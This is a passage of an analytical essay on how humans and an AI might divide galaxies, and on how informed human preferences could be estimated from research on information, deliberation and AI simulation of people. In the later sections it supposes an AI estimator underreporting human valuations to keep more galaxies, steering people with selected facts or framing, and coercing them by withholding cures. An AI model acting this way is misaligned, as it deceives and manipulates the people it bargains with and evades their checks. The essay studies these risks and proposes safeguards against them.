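But the claim that 0.01% would be almost as good as everything is itself an estimate of what humans prefer. It may be right for Ben, but Ana puts 70 points on the galaxies. If their value to her rises in proportion to their number, 0.01% of them would add only 0.007 points to the 30 she gets from Earth, while 10% would add 7.

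## How informed preferences have been estimated, and how accurately

Whether people would be nearly content with 0.01% of the universe depends on what they would want if they understood what could be done with the rest. Nobody seems to have tried to measure that. But researchers have studied how knowledge changes which light bulbs, painkillers, public policies and medical care people want, and their results give some idea of how accurately informed preferences could be estimated.

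### Telling people and asking again

The most direct method is to ask people what they want, give them the facts, and ask again. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, tried this with 1,533 Americans, who each had $10 to spend on either a compact fluorescent light bulb or a pack of four incandescent ones. Most made 15 choices at different prices, read two screens of information, and made 15 more. One choice, picked at random, was carried out, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

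In one experiment, some people learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, including electricity. The rest read general facts about light bulbs. The cost information raised the amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb relative to the incandescents by an average of $2.30. When the two packages cost the same, about 77% of the informed group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the other group.

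The remaining 23% had seen the costs and still preferred incandescents. Like Ben, they seem to have wanted something else. Allcott and Taubinsky conclude that ignorance and inattention alone don't justify a ban on incandescent bulbs, because a ban would harm these people more than it helped those who had been mistaken. Adding the average correction to everyone's score for the galaxies would be a similar error, because it would give Ben part of a correction that only Ana needed.

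The $2.30 measures people's earlier mistake only if the screens corrected their beliefs, drew their attention to the costs, and did nothing else. Allcott and Taubinsky think this assumption is perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. For instance, people might have chosen the fluorescent bulb to please the researchers. To guard against this, some participants also read about the bulb's drawbacks (it contains mercury and takes longer to warm up), and the results were not detectably different.

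In a second experiment, at a large home improvement store, the information had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs shoppers bought. Perhaps they could already find the facts in the store, or had too many other things to look at. Anyone estimating informed preferences would have to decide which setting better measures what informed people want.

A few lines of text can inform people about the running cost of a light bulb, but informing them about public policy takes longer. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling for such questions in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they survey the participants again. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time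 and resources to consider the issue.

Deliberative polling would suit questions about galaxies better than two screens of text, since much of what people might want from a galaxy is for others, and they may need to hear objections before they know what they think. But participants respond to one another as well as to the facts. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polls, people tended to change places relative to one another instead of all moving the same way, and in one event they disagreed more afterwards on 9% of the items. The support that others voiced in the discussions strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when it came with a good argument. The analysis excludes people who answered "no opinion", who might well be the majority in a first survey about galaxies.

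Talking to an AI would be much cheaper than holding a deliberative poll. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed policies from four earlier deliberative polls, and the rest discussed travel. After policy conversations averaging ten minutes, opinions on 65 proposals tended to shift in the same directions as they had in the polls. The travel conversations had no such effect.

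The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls but did not shrink in the AI conversations. Participants in both had learned more about the policies, so it is unclear which set of opinions should count as the informed one.

### Copying people who know more

Researchers can also estimate informed preferences from the choices of people who already know the facts. In 2013, 100 Bayer aspirin tablets cost $6.29 at the American pharmacy chain CVS, while CVS's own version, with the same dose and active ingredient, cost $1.99. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) combined records of 77 million shopping trips with surveys of the shoppers' jobs and knowledge. On average, households chose a national brand of headache remedy 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists.

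Suppose a shopper pays the extra $4.30 for Bayer because he thinks the name is worth an extra $5. If it is really worth only $1 to him, he would be $3.30 better off choosing as a pharmacist would.

Pharmacists may differ from other shoppers in ways other than knowledge, so Bronnenberg and colleagues compared people with similar incomes who shopped at the same chain, in the same area, during the same three months. They also looked separately at shoppers who could name every active ingredient and believed that store brands were just as safe. Among them, occupation made little difference to what they bought, which suggests that knowledge explains most of the difference between pharmacists' purchases and other shoppers'.

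The comparison also assumes that a brand is really worth the same to experts and to everyone else. This is plausible for aspirin, but people can know all about a food and still like different versions of it. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, chefs were on average only 2% less likely than other people to buy national brands, and in 93 of them they seemed more likely to. With galaxies, Ana and Ben can know the same facts and give scores of 70 and 5. An estimator who treated Ana as the expert would give Ben a claim he doesn't want, and one who treated Ben as the expert would deny Ana her claim.

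A statistical model can allow for some of these differences. Bronnenberg and colleagues compare their method to one that the political scientist Larry Bartels used in 1996 to study voting. Another political scientist, Scott Althaus, later applied the idea to opinions on public issues. The method needs a survey that asks people what they think and also tests what they know. In a simple version, the model for a person in group x is

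opinion = a(x) + b(x)k,

where k runs from 0 for someone who knows none of the facts to 1 for someone who knows them all. The model estimates a and b for each group, then predicts everyone's opinion with k set to 1.

Suppose half of a population are farmers and half are engineers. Farmers who know nothing about galaxies give them 4 points on average, and farmers who know all the facts give them 20. For engineers, the figures are 10 and 60. The model's informed average is then 40, halfway between 20 and 60. Simply averaging the scores of the best-informed people would give a higher figure if most of them were engineers. (These numbers are invented.)

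But an engineer may know a lot about galaxies because she has loved space since childhood. Her enthusiasm could then explain both her knowledge and her high score, and teaching the same facts to another engineer might do little to change his. Allcott and Taubinsky avoided this problem by randomly choosing who received the information. The model also can't estimate preferences beyond k = 1, which represents the best-informed people in the survey. If an AI knows a use for galaxies that no human has heard of, the model can't show how learning about it would change people's preferences.

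### Asking relatives

When a patient is too ill to decide about their own treatment, doctors often ask a relative or someone the patient chose earlier, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes this as a way of respecting the values the patient held when they were last able to decide.

Researchers test these stand-ins with imaginary cases. In one, patients suppose that a stroke has left them in a coma from which they are unlikely to wake, and say whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if it stopped. The stand-in then predicts the patient's answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins, reports that stand-ins were right 68% of the time overall. Stand-ins whom patients had chosen were no more accurate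 than next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't help.

The following year, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule based on what most Americans want, which uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the same cases, which were probably easier than most, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the stand-ins, who knew the patients, 78.4%.

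These figures measure how well people predict what a healthy or still competent patient says about an imaginary illness. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that nobody can find out what patients want once they are incapacitated. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of AI tools for predicting patients' preferences, adds that those preferences can change radically when people become ill. A daughter could therefore predict all of her father's answers correctly and still choose something he would no longer want.

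Some researchers would have a computer replace or assist the relatives. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and describes a formal 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about treatment, then predicting a patient's wishes from the answers of people similar in age, education, religion and so on. A newer version would train a language model on the patient's own messages and other digital records.

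Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if a patient's records contain relevant evidence, people can read it themselves, with more of its context than the model would keep. If the records contain none, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want. Ana probably didn't mention galaxies in her emails. She might have written that she hopes to have many generations of descendants, but anyone could read that without a model.

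This objection may underrate weak evidence. A thousand remarks about family, risk and religion might together predict an opinion, even if no single remark would.

### AI models of individual people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested whether AI can predict people's survey answers from information about them. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also filled in surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. In the revised version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 various kinds of information about each person and asked it to predict survey answers it hadn't seen. They left out questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

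| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| AI with the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| AI with the interview | 69.4% |
| AI with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People gave the same answer twice only 79.5% of the time, so no method could be expected to predict their answers much more accurately than that. The AI given the most information closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and this benchmark. Predictions based only on demographics such as age, sex and education were hardly more accurate than predictions that ignored who the person was.

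Marchegiani could point out that a conventional program, trained on other people's answers to the same questions, was 72.6% accurate. It used correlations between survey answers and had no understanding of anyone. But it also used each person's own answers to other questions, so a person's records can be useful even when they don't directly address the question.

The interview and surveys did not improve the AI's predictions in economic games, in which people divided or invested real money. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and surveys, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The AI also overestimated how intent people were on maximizing their earnings. In one of these games, a person decides how much money to keep and how much to give to someone else. That decision is closer to dividing galaxies than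 a question about religion is.

An AI can also predict a group's average answer well but its individual members' answers badly. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined AI copies of 2,058 Americans, each based on the person's answers to hundreds of questions. In earlier tests, the copies had predicted answers they hadn't seen with 71.7% accuracy. Wang and colleagues used 12 experiments in which people saw one of two versions of a problem, and tested whether the copies predicted who would answer higher or lower than others who saw the same version. The median correlation was 0.028, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

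One experiment tested whether the wording of a choice affected the answer. The effect was fairly similar for the humans (0.76 standard deviations) and their AI copies (0.94). But the correlation between individuals' answers and their copies' was only 0.003, so a copy matched its own human barely better than it matched the other participants. The copies ran on GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model. Wang and colleagues tested six models in a second study and found that newer ones did better in some respects, but not reliably in those that would let researchers survey fewer people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires, where a low average error often came from answers close to what people in general would say.

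If humanity is one party with one claim, an accurate average might be enough. But errors in that average can change the claim a lot. By the earlier formula, an estimate of 70 points, give or take 10, supports a claim to anything from one-sixth to three-eighths of the galaxies, or about 3.3 billion to 7.5 billion. And if people have separate claims, an estimator who gets the average right can still be wrong about individuals and give Ana's galaxies to Ben.

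### Simulating a better-informed public

All of this concerns answers that people give with the knowledge they already have. Estimating their informed preferences would require predicting what they would say after learning more. A deliberative poll allows a direct check of such predictions, because it records people's opinions before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They built AI agents from the records of 498 people who answered the first survey, had the agents discuss the reactors, and compared their opinions with those of the real panel at each stage. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how they changed.

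Other experiments in the same paper suggest why. Jang and colleagues had groups of six agents discuss policy questions such as how to protect the environment. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds, and they answered one another's points as in a real discussion. But in five of the six models tested, the groups ended up in nearly the same place on average when each agent could see only its own earlier remarks. On six of seven questions, it also made little difference whether a group started all in favour, all against or evenly divided.

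This is a problem for the proposal to simulate someone's reflection many times and count only what the simulations agree on. If 85 of Ben's 100 simulated selves came to value the galaxies, the agreement might come from the model they all ran on, and running more simulations wouldn't reveal this.

The agents were also too alike. With the original questionnaire, two agents of the same sex and region, with similar ages and education, picked the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people from such a group. An estimator with this fault could miss the difference between Ana and Ben. Jang and colleagues ran the models with extended reasoning turned off, so the models might do better with other settings.

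Even a perfect simulation of the reactor poll would show only that an AI could predict that poll. The panel might have reached different conclusions with other experts or another month of discussion. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences alone can't determine what counts as "full information", so anyone who corrects them has to rely on a judgment that doesn't come from those preferences. Few people would dispute that the electricity bill is relevant to choosing a light bulb. But people would have to agree on what a briefing about a galaxy should include before they could judge whether an estimate of informed preferences was accurate.

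### Helping people work out what they want

Someone with no opinion about galaxies may need help forming one more than they need facts. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system designed to help people form opinions. In their first study, 21 people viewed examples of a computer character picking apples in a shared orchard and judged whether it was behaving respectfully. In a conversation of about 16 minutes, the system guessed which features mattered to each person, suggested others they might consider, and asked for a response. It then predicted the person's judgments of new examples with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version that skipped the reflective part. In a second study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and accuracy was 65% with the reflective part and 53% without it.

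These scores were based on judgments people made after the conversation, and several of them said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people's views moving closer to the system's. The same doubt would apply to a conversation that raised Carla's score for the galaxies, and correctly predicting her new score wouldn't resolve it.

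In the self-driving car study, a simple neural network given 30 of each person's decisions reached 79% accuracy, well above the conversational system, which used only six examples. When people can make many decisions of the relevant kind, observing those decisions may work better than talking to them. This doesn't apply to decisions about galaxies, because nobody has made any real ones.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that infers someone's preferences from their choices, puts them into words, and lets the person confirm or remove each one. If the system inferred that Ben placed little value on people who don't exist yet, he could say whether that was right. He would be a good judge of whether the statement described him now, but a worse judge of what he would think after learning something new.

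### When nobody knows enough yet

In each of these studies, someone already understood the good, or at least the choice on offer. Researchers knew what the bulbs cost to run, pharmacists knew what was in the tablets, and the experts at a deliberative poll could answer questions about the policies. Distant resources have no informed buyers whose choices could serve as a guide. Astronomers know what a galaxy is made of, but not what a very advanced civilisation could do with one. Expertise in one kind of good also doesn't carry over far to other kinds. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that working in health care did not predict which brand of salt or sugar people bought.

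Participants in a deliberative poll could still learn the facts that people already know. That would correct Dan, who had misjudged the distances, and perhaps Carla, who hadn't grasped the numbers, but it would not correct Ana if only an AI knew that galaxies could keep human minds running.

If the AI then told people what it knew, researchers could go back to the method of the light bulb experiment and measure people's preferences again. They wouldn't have to brief eight billion people. Wang and colleagues use a standard technique that combines AI predictions for many people with real answers from a few. In its simplest form, the estimate is

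(1/N) Σ Ŷ_i + (1/n) Σ (Y_j − Ŷ_j).

The first term is the average AI prediction, Ŷ, for N people whom nobody has asked. The second is the average error for n people who have given a real answer, Y. Suppose an AI predicts that informed people would give the galaxies 40 points on average, which would mean no claim. A thousand randomly chosen people then receive the briefing. The AI predicted an average of 42 for them, but their answers average 57. Adding the error of 15 to the original 40 gives 55, which would mean a claim to one-eleventh of the galaxies.

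Nearly all of the estimate's precision comes from the thousand real answers. Even with a very large number of predictions, the technique can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most the square of the correlation between predicted and real answers. For the best of Wang and colleagues' 12 experiments, this is 6.7%, about as useful as adding 7% more people to the panel. At the median correlation, it is less than 0.1%. Anyone with access to a properly informed panel could therefore almost ignore the AI's predictions, but there is no way to correct the predictions without such a panel.

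The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on what the panel hears, and the party that knows most about galaxies may also want them for itself. An estimator could practise on easier cases first. Researchers could give it only what people wrote before an invention became common, ask it to predict what those people would later pay for the invention, and compare the prediction with what happened. Accurate predictions would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because people who live with an invention for years often develop new wants as well as learn what it does.

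## Who should make the estimate when the AI is a party

An AI that wanted the galaxies might be the best judge of what informed humans would want, because it would know more than anyone about what galaxies can be used for. But it would also keep more galaxies if it underestimated how much informed humans would value them. In the earlier example, informed humans give the galaxies 70 points and the AI gives them 80. Humans keep Earth and have a claim to 1 − 50/g of the galaxies, where g is now the score the estimator reports for humans.

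| Reported g | Human share of the galaxies | Worth to humans, with Earth, by their true informed valuation | Worth to the AI of its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 28.6% | 50 | 57.1 |
| 60 | 16.7% | 41.7 | 66.7 |
| 50 | 0 | 30 | 80 |

If the AI lowered its reported estimate from 70 to 69, it would gain about 200 million galaxies. Nobody could prove that it had cheated, since an honest estimate might easily be wrong by ten points.

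An estimator on the human side would have the opposite temptation, but the AI could defend itself more easily than humans could. If the estimator reported 90, humans would get four-ninths of the galaxies and the AI would get only about 44 of its 100 points. The AI would notice because it knows its own valuation, whereas humans who don't know their informed valuation can't tell when they have received less than half of it.

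### Deciding for people who can't decide

Courts often have to say how one person should decide for another, usually for someone who has lost the ability to manage their own affairs. *Surrogate Decision-Making Standards for Guardians* (Whitton and Frolik, 2012) describes the two main standards. Under substituted judgment, a guardian chooses what the person would have chosen if still able to. Under best interests, the guardian chooses whatever would do the person the most good.

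Whitton and Frolik checked the main guardianship laws of the 50 American states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Of these, 28 gave guardians no general standard. Another 18 mentioned the person's wishes or values, usually alongside their best interests, and the remaining six mentioned only best interests. So the law has no settled rule for an estimator to adopt.

The two standards could give Ana very different claims. Substituted judgment counts what she would want if she knew the facts, including what she would want for descendants and strangers, and this comes to her 70 points. Best interests, read narrowly, covers only her own good, and a healthy, comfortable Earth might provide nearly all of that. An AI could apply this standard honestly and give humans no galaxies. Substituted judgment is the better guide if claims follow informed preferences.

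*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. An AI might answer the question better than anyone and still have no authority to act on its answer. According to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, most patients want their loved ones to decide for them, even though relatives predict their wishes correctly only about two-thirds of the time. People evidently care about who decides as well as how accurately their wishes are predicted.

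The comparison with patients is imperfect. Somebody has to guess what a patient in a coma would want because nobody can explain the options to them. Humans dividing space with an AI are awake but uninformed, and a doctor with an uninformed patient should explain the options and ask. An estimate is needed only where explaining isn't practical, perhaps because there are eight billion people to inform or because the facts are too hard to convey.

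### Loyalty and disclosure

Guardians, trustees, lawyers and doctors are fiduciaries, meaning they use their own judgment on behalf of someone who has to rely on it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on designing AI assistants as fiduciaries, stresses how unequal this relationship is, since the fiduciary has expertise that the other person lacks and could use it to take advantage of them. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sets out four fiduciary duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Lange applies them to companies that run AI assistants, but most of the reasoning also applies to an AI bargaining with humans.

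The duty of loyalty forbids a fiduciary to put her own interests ahead of the other person's. She breaches it by making a decision under a conflict of interest, even if no harm results. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. This strict rule suits an estimate of g because anyone could show that the estimator gained from a low number, even though nobody could show that a reported 60 was dishonest.

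By Lange's rule, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if she can, and otherwise neutralise it so that it doesn't affect her judgment. If she can't do either, she must stop. A company might try to neutralise a conflict by separating the teams involved, recording the reasons for decisions and letting outsiders review them. Lange doubts that this can yet work for assistants whose training rewards keeping users engaged, because the company's interest is so hard to separate from what the assistant learns to do. Neutralising the conflict would be at least as hard for an AI whose share of the galaxies follows directly from the number it reports, so under the same rule that AI shouldn't make the estimate.

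The AI could object that it never agreed to be anyone's fiduciary. Lange accepts that fiduciary duties arise only when one party has undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in another's interest, and the other reasonably relies on this. A rival bidder at an auction hasn't done that, but an AI would have if it offered to work out what humans would want and invited them to trust its answer. An AI that bargains against humans therefore shouldn't also advise them.

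Excluding the AI from the estimate would waste its knowledge unless the AI also had to disclose it. A fiduciary's duty of candour requires her to reveal the facts that the other person needs to protect their interests. English divorce courts demand much the same of opposing spouses, so this duty needn't depend on the AI being a fiduciary. A fiduciary's duty of care also requires her to find out what she reasonably could. An AI couldn't plead ignorance about whether galaxies could keep human minds running if it had avoided studying the question because it might have to give up billions of galaxies.

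One drawback of the duty to find out, Lange notes, is that a company has to watch its users more closely and so gains power over them. An estimator would also have to study people closely, and what it learned about how they form preferences would help it change those preferences.

The analogy with guardians is weakest on enforcement. A court can usually check a guardian's reasoning by reading the same bank statements and medical records and hearing from relatives who disagree, and it can replace a guardian who has cheated. But it might be unable to follow an AI's estimate at all, and it could do little to an AI stronger than the government that enforces the court's rulings.

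### A guardian that wanted the land

In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court judged a guardian that had taken its ward's property for itself. American courts had long treated Congress as the guardian of Native American tribes' property, and Congress had taken the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty had reserved for the Sioux. In 1874 an army expedition confirmed that there was gold in the hills, and the next year a government commission offered $6 million for them. The Sioux leaders knew about the minerals and wanted at least $70 million. A claims commission later put the land's 1877 market value at $17.1 million, about three times the government's offer and a quarter of the Sioux leaders' minimum.

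The treaty required three-quarters of the adult Sioux men to sign any sale for it to be valid. After the talks failed, Congress made further food rations conditional on giving up the hills. A second commission arrived with a prepared text and collected signatures from only about 10% of the men, but Congress made the agreement law anyway. The Sioux couldn't sue until Congress passed a special act in 1920.

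Under an older precedent, judges presumed that Congress had acted in good faith towards the tribes. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to rely on that presumption and called for a thorough and impartial examination of the historical record. Ruling 103 years after the taking, it upheld an award of $17.1 million with interest from 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land.

We shouldn't presume that an AI with a stake in its own estimate is acting in good faith either. But the Sioux had advantages that humans might lack. They knew about the gold, they could eventually appeal to a court whose rulings the government obeyed, and that court could use a market value.

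### Five possible estimators

A good estimator would know enough, be loyal to the people concerned, be open to checking, and have some right to decide for them. None of the obvious candidates does well on all four.

| Estimator | Knowledge | Loyalty to humans | Openness to checking | Right to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI that wants the galaxies | Highest | Worst | Poor | None |
| A separate AI working for humans | High, if it gets the facts | Uncertain | Poor alone, better with rivals | Only if people appoint it |
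| Human experts or a court | Low on galaxies, fair on people | Good | Good | Some, through the law |
| An elected body | Low | Good for voters, weaker for descendants | Good | Strongest |
| People's later selves | High | Good unless their aims change | None until they exist | Disputed |

A separate AI working for humans might know nearly as much as the AI it faced, provided the other AI disclosed what it knew. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) studied an AI agent for planning future medical care in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. They report 86.7% agreement with the agent and suggest that such agents could act as personal advocates. But agreement is a poor test of loyalty, because people would also agree with a persuasive but disloyal agent.

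An AI advocate could also be disloyal without wanting any galaxies for itself. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) counts it as a failure of loyalty when an agent follows its developer's idea of harmlessness at the expense of the person it acts for. An advocate trained to think that enormous populations were a bad use of a galaxy might similarly lower Ana's score for that reason. It might also simply misjudge her. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a model trained on a whole population may under-represent minority values, so if most people were like Ben, the advocate might give Ana 5 points as well.

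Human experts and courts are easier to question, but they would depend on AIs for facts about galaxies and might struggle to tell which of two AI witnesses was right. They would also have a stake, since a judge who reported 80 instead of 70 would gain galaxies for her own side. Their right to decide comes partly from how they were appointed. Brock, in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, traces part of a court-appointed guardian's authority to the democratic process behind the appointment, but adds that this gives no reason to prefer any particular kind of person as guardian. A legislature could therefore presumably give the same authority to an AI.

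Elected bodies have the best right to speak for the public, but they answer to people alive now, who may prefer a quick settlement and cures for their diseases to a larger share for their descendants. The electorate might also come to include AIs. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, suggests giving AIs political rights and expects that they would eventually make nearly all decisions, because there could be so many of them. If that happened before the division, most of the voters choosing an estimator could be AIs with claims of their own.

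People's later selves don't exist yet, so consulting them now would mean simulating them, and whoever ran the simulation would be the real estimator. If everyone waited for the actual later selves, the AI could influence who they became in the meantime. Even without interference, the later selves would have an interest in the result. A later Ben who had come to love galaxies would gain by exaggerating how much his earlier self would have wanted them.

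### Whether AIs will be good enough at philosophy

Estimating Ana's score requires some physics and a conversation about what she wants. Extrapolating Ben's preferences requires much more, because the estimator has to decide which kind of reflection counts and whether the person Ben would become after it still speaks for him.

People argued about whether AIs will be good at such questions in the online discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario in which the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). According to one of its supplements, finding the exact boundaries of torture and slavery might take serious reflection by a superintelligent AI. A commenter asked why, if AIs could do that, the delegates in the scenario didn't have them solve the rest of moral philosophy before negotiating a treaty about space. They also objected that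 the plan didn't seem to explain how the AIs had become good at philosophy, as if superintelligence automatically included that skill.

The reply on behalf of the scenario's team was that AIs might be able to solve nearly all of these problems, and that using them to do so was basically the right move. But the respondent conceded that making AIs this competent "may be very difficult and not happen by default", and that the team should have thought and written about this more carefully. The scenario mostly relies on giving many people years to work with AIs of roughly human ability, in the hope that they make progress.

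In a separate discussion, one participant assumed that AI would do what its developers intended, and estimated a 30 or 40% chance that it would by default be competent enough at philosophy to avoid mistakes that cause an existential catastrophe. Another participant expected AI assistants to have no philosophical views of their own to act on. Such assistants could work out what follows from each view and leave the choice to people.

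The concession seems right. Developers can train an AI to write code because they can tell whether the code works, but nobody can check an estimate of what Ben would want after a thousand years.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality, because such AIs could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than any human. The essay would first require strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and success at lower-stakes work such as running a company. It also suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. These tests are sensible, but an AI could pass them all and still have a conflict of interest over its own share. The essay also proposes a deal that, like the trades between moral views described earlier, would leave only nearby space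 to present human values. That assumes humans have no claim to distant space for their own purposes.

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) would use AI models only as advisers. A language model has learned from people of many classes, religions and countries without belonging to any of them, so its judgments about justice may be less partial than one person's. It can look for counterexamples to people's views and inconsistencies in them, and point out whose perspective is missing. But Neuman thinks this apparent impartiality may depend on the model having nothing at stake, and warns that an AI agent with lasting goals could become another interested party.

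Even a model without a stake can mislead people through what Neuman calls "alignment-induced consensus". Training can reward models for acknowledging every perspective, avoiding offence and recommending compromise. The resulting moderate answer hides disagreement among people. If ten such models estimated how informed humans would divide their points between Earth and the galaxies, they might all answer 50 for each, a seemingly even-handed split that gives humans no galaxies. Neuman recommends comparing models before and after this training to find the source of their apparent agreement.

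### Steering people with true facts

An estimator that also briefs people can make its own predictions come true. Suppose six true facts about galaxies affect the score people give them. Three facts each raise the score by 10 points, the other three each lower it by 10, and people who hear all six give the galaxies 60.

| What people hear | Their score for the galaxies | Their claim to the galaxies |
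|---|---|---|
| All six facts | 60 | 1/6 |
| Only the three discouraging facts | 30 | 0 |
| Only the three encouraging facts | 90 | 4/9 |

An estimator could predict a score of 30, mention only the discouraging facts, and turn out to be exactly right without lying. Anyone who tested the prediction by asking people afterwards would trust the estimator more.

An AI may be able to bias the estimate without leaving anything out. Whitton and Frolik give the example of a doctor who can say either that 30% of patients with a given condition recover or that 70% never regain consciousness. Families may be more likely to choose life-prolonging treatment if the doctor talks about recovery. An estimator could likewise describe a galaxy as a home for trillions of people or as a place that nobody now alive will ever see.

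The estimator therefore shouldn't write the briefing, or at least not alone. Each side could choose some of the facts and question the other's choices in front of a panel. The organisers could also split the panel randomly in half and give both halves the same facts, but in a different order and with different wording. If one half scored the galaxies at 40 and the other at 70, the presentation would be affecting the scores too much to base a claim on either.

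### Rivals, published assumptions and a vote

Two rival estimators can expose what a single estimator would hide. Suppose one working for humans reports 80 and one working for the AI reports 55. A judge who split the difference would encourage both to exaggerate. In American baseball, salary arbitrators must pick either the player's figure or the team's, which gives each side a reason to stay near what the arbitrator is likely to find reasonable. The same rule would work here only if the judge has some independent idea of the answer and the estimators neither run on the same model nor collude.

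Publishing the assumptions behind an estimate helps most when the correction is simple. Ana's 70 points depend on what she wants, which she can confirm, and on what a galaxy's energy can do, which physicists can at least partly test. If the estimator published only the final number, Ana would have nothing specific to dispute. Nobody could check a thousand-year extrapolation of Ben this way, which is a good reason to give it little weight when the estimator has a stake.

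Neuman also suggests testing models by describing the same situation with different group names, including invented ones such as the Orins and the Belans, and checking whether the model's judgment changes. An estimator could judge a division between Orins and Belans without being told which were human. If it gave the humans a smaller claim once the real names were restored, it would be favouring the AI. Neuman thinks an AI with its own interests would have to judge without knowing whether it was going to be human or artificial. However, a capable AI could probably still identify the human party from details such as a need for air.

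People could also vote on the estimate before it binds them, but a simulated vote wouldn't be enough. Neuman argues that a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, and calls this practice "technocratic ventriloquism".

A real vote protects people only if they understand what they are voting on. Otherwise they might ratify the original settlement, which most of them were ready to accept immediately. They must also be able to refuse safely. The Sioux who signed in 1876 faced losing their food, and a yes vote would mean just as little if the AI could respond to a no by taking everything or withholding its cures. If the fallback were an equal split of Earth and the galaxies, people like Ana could safely refuse a low estimate. That split is worth 50 points by their informed valuation, the same as an honest division, while a reported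 score of 60 would leave them with 41.7.

The size of the majority matters too. If Congress had kept to the Sioux treaty's three-quarters rule, a little over a quarter of the men could have blocked even a fair sale. That seems acceptable when refusing is safe, because an estimator can revise a figure that people wrongly reject, but nobody may be able to undo one that they wrongly accept. But a three-quarters rule wouldn't help Ana if nine people in ten were like Ben. They could happily ratify an estimate that gave humans no galaxies, and she would lose her claim unless she could refuse the estimate on her own behalf.

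## Agreements that do not need a final valuation now

Humans and the AI may never agree on whom to trust to estimate what the galaxies are worth. They could still sign an agreement about what both sides already understand, such as who keeps Earth and when the cures arrive, and leave most of the galaxies for later. Or they could divide the galaxies now, on terms that adjust if the galaxies turn out to be worth more than people thought. Governments have tried versions of both ideas with land, factories and the seabed, and several of these attempts went badly for the side that knew less.

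### Waiting, and dividing in instalments

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, has a supplement titled "Space Governance Plan". An online critique of the scenario reports two of the supplement's ideas for slowing the division of space resources. People might have to wait before selling their claims, a rule the supplement calls somewhat paternalistic. Or the world might distribute 10% of the resources now, another 10% in a century, another 10% in a millennium, and so on.

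Both ideas are for dividing space among people. Instalments would also suit a division with an AI, because they limit how much humans can give away before learning what it was worth. In the earlier example, informed humans have a claim to two-sevenths of the galaxies, on top of Earth. Suppose they don't know this and let the AI take every instalment. If they find out after two instalments, 80% of the galaxies are left, and they can recover their full share by taking about 36% of the remainder. They can still do so after seven instalments, when 30% is left. After eight, only 20% is left, and taking all of it would give them 30 + 14 = 44 points instead of 50.

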